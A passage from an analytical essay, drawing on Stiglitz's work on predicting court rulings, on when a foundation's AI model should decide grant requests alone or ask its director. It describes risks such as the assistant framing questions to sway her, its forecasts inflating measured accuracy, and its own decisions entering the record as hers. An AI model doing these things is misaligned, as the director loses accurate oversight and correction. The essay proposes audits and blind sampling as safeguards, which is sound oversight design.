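The rule depends on the true chance that the prediction is right, but the assistant has only an estimate. The prompt that the National Law Review used for *Chatrie* had three confidence levels, "high", "medium" and "low", which are too coarse for a threshold of 0.9.

The probabilities from Stiglitz's model have an average calibration error of 0.058 on votes. If an assistant overstated its confidence by that much, a stated probability of 0.9 would mean a true chance of 0.842, and the expected loss from acting would be 1.58 instead of 1. To keep the true chance at 0.9, it would need a stated probability of 0.958 before acting. An assistant that understated its confidence by the same amount could act at 0.842. The calibration error measures the size of the gaps between stated and true probabilities but not their direction, so it doesn't show which adjustment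 to make.

Stiglitz found an error of about 0.09 for case outcomes, using three probability bands because there were so few cases. A cautious assistant with that error would wait for a stated probability of 0.99 before acting, so it would hardly ever act.

Average calibration can also hide overconfidence on novel requests. Suppose an assistant states 0.9 confidence on each of 100 requests and gets 90 right: 76 of the 80 familiar ones and 14 of the 20 novel ones. Its overall calibration looks perfect, yet acting on a novel request leads to an average loss of 3. The foundation should therefore check calibration separately for requests that seem novel.

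Stiglitz reports that his model was right whenever it was at least 75% confident of a case's outcome. He doesn't say how many cases that covers, but his description of the forecasts suggests about 14 of the 56. With the penalties used above, 10 points for a wrong action and 1 for a question, acting on every case would have totaled 100 points, because the model got ten outcomes wrong. Asking about every case would have totaled 56, and acting on those 14 while asking about the other 42 would have totaled 42.

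That is a real saving, but the evidence for it is weak. A forecaster with a true accuracy of 85% would get 14 predictions in a row right about one time in ten. No one could have known beforehand that 75% was a safe threshold, and under the rule above, a stated confidence of 75% would have been far too low to justify acting.

### A principal can answer back

A forecaster of the Court can't ask Justice Kavanaugh how he intends to vote, and so has to rely on the record. But the director can answer the assistant's questions and correct its reasons as well as its decisions. She might say that she would fund the van if the company published its costs, which the assistant could not have learned from old files.

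She is also easier to influence. Her answer might depend on whether the assistant describes the request as "a company wants our money to run a van" or as "four villages have no doctor". This danger is greatest when she has not yet formed a view, which is common with novel requests. The assistant should give her the main facts on each side and hear her answer before revealing its forecast.

Judges may face similar pressure. Stiglitz cites a March 2026 talk in which Chief Justice Roberts worried that ruling against a confident algorithmic prediction might take "a great deal of courage".

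Influence of this kind also makes tests of the assistant's accuracy unreliable. Suppose its forecasts match 79% of the decisions the director makes without seeing them. If she starts seeing them before she decides, and gives way in half the cases where she would have disagreed, the match rises to 89.5%. The assistant has not improved, but it now appears to be almost at the threshold for acting alone. To measure the assistant's real accuracy, the foundation has to keep hiding the forecasts from her for a random sample of requests.

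### When guesses enter the record

If an assistant's guesses enter the record as its principal's decisions, they can soon outnumber the real ones. The director has refused 18 of 24 late requests from ordinary applicants, or 75%. Suppose the foundation lets the assistant decide the next 24, and it always picks the more likely answer, so it refuses them all. If the foundation files these as her decisions, the record will show 42 refusals out of 48, or 87.5%. After another 24, it will show 66 out of 72, or about 92%.

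The assistant's apparent confidence has passed 0.9, although it has received no new information about her since the first 24 requests. If her habits haven't changed, she would have approved about 12 of the 48 requests it refused.

The foundation can prevent this by storing who made each decision and keeping the assistant's decisions out of the precedents. The fact that she didn't overrule the assistant is also weak evidence, unless she read the file. She would get better evidence by deciding ten randomly chosen requests each month that the assistant would otherwise have handled, without seeing its answers. After thirty agreements in a row, she could be fairly confident that it was right on at least 90% of such requests, since an assistant that was right 90% of the time would have only about a 4% chance of agreeing with her thirty times in a row.

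### Leaving room to change her mind

Stiglitz raises a related problem about courts that careful record-keeping would not solve. People who can accurately predict how a court would rule can obey the law more easily and settle disputes more cheaply. But a model learns from past decisions, and courts change the law partly by hearing cases that past decisions suggest will fail. If people stop bringing those cases, courts lose opportunities to reconsider the law.

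Stiglitz's example is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against racial segregation in public schools. Thurgood Marshall, who argued the case, doubted that a majority of the justices would overturn the precedent allowing segregation. Stiglitz thinks a predictive model would probably have forecast defeat. Marshall's side went ahead anyway, so Stiglitz claims that heavy reliance on prediction would slow the law's development, not stop it.

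Stiglitz also expects smaller losses. Most legal change comes from courts distinguishing one ordinary case from another, and each settlement removes an occasion for a judge to explain where a rule ends. With fewer new opinions to learn from, the models could become less accurate. People might then misjudge their chances and go to court more often, producing new decisions, but Stiglitz sees no guarantee that this would restore a healthy balance. His argument is mostly theoretical. The closest evidence he cites is a study showing that state courts now decide fewer disputes over online consumer contracts, leaving that part of the law less developed. That decline accompanied a move to private arbitration, so the study is evidence of what happens when courts see fewer cases, but not that prediction reduces their number.

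The foundation could have a similar problem on a smaller scale. Once companies learn that the assistant refuses businesses, they may stop applying, and the director will never see the clinic van that might have changed her mind. Unlike a court, which must wait for someone to bring a case, she can reopen a refusal or invite an application whenever she likes, provided she knows what she has been missing.

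The assistant could send its principal one in twenty of its most confident refusals, chosen at random, along with a list of the kinds of applicant who have stopped applying. Only these questions would reveal a change in her views on matters the assistant considers settled. Under the rule for a single request, the assistant would not ask them, because it is almost sure of the answers.
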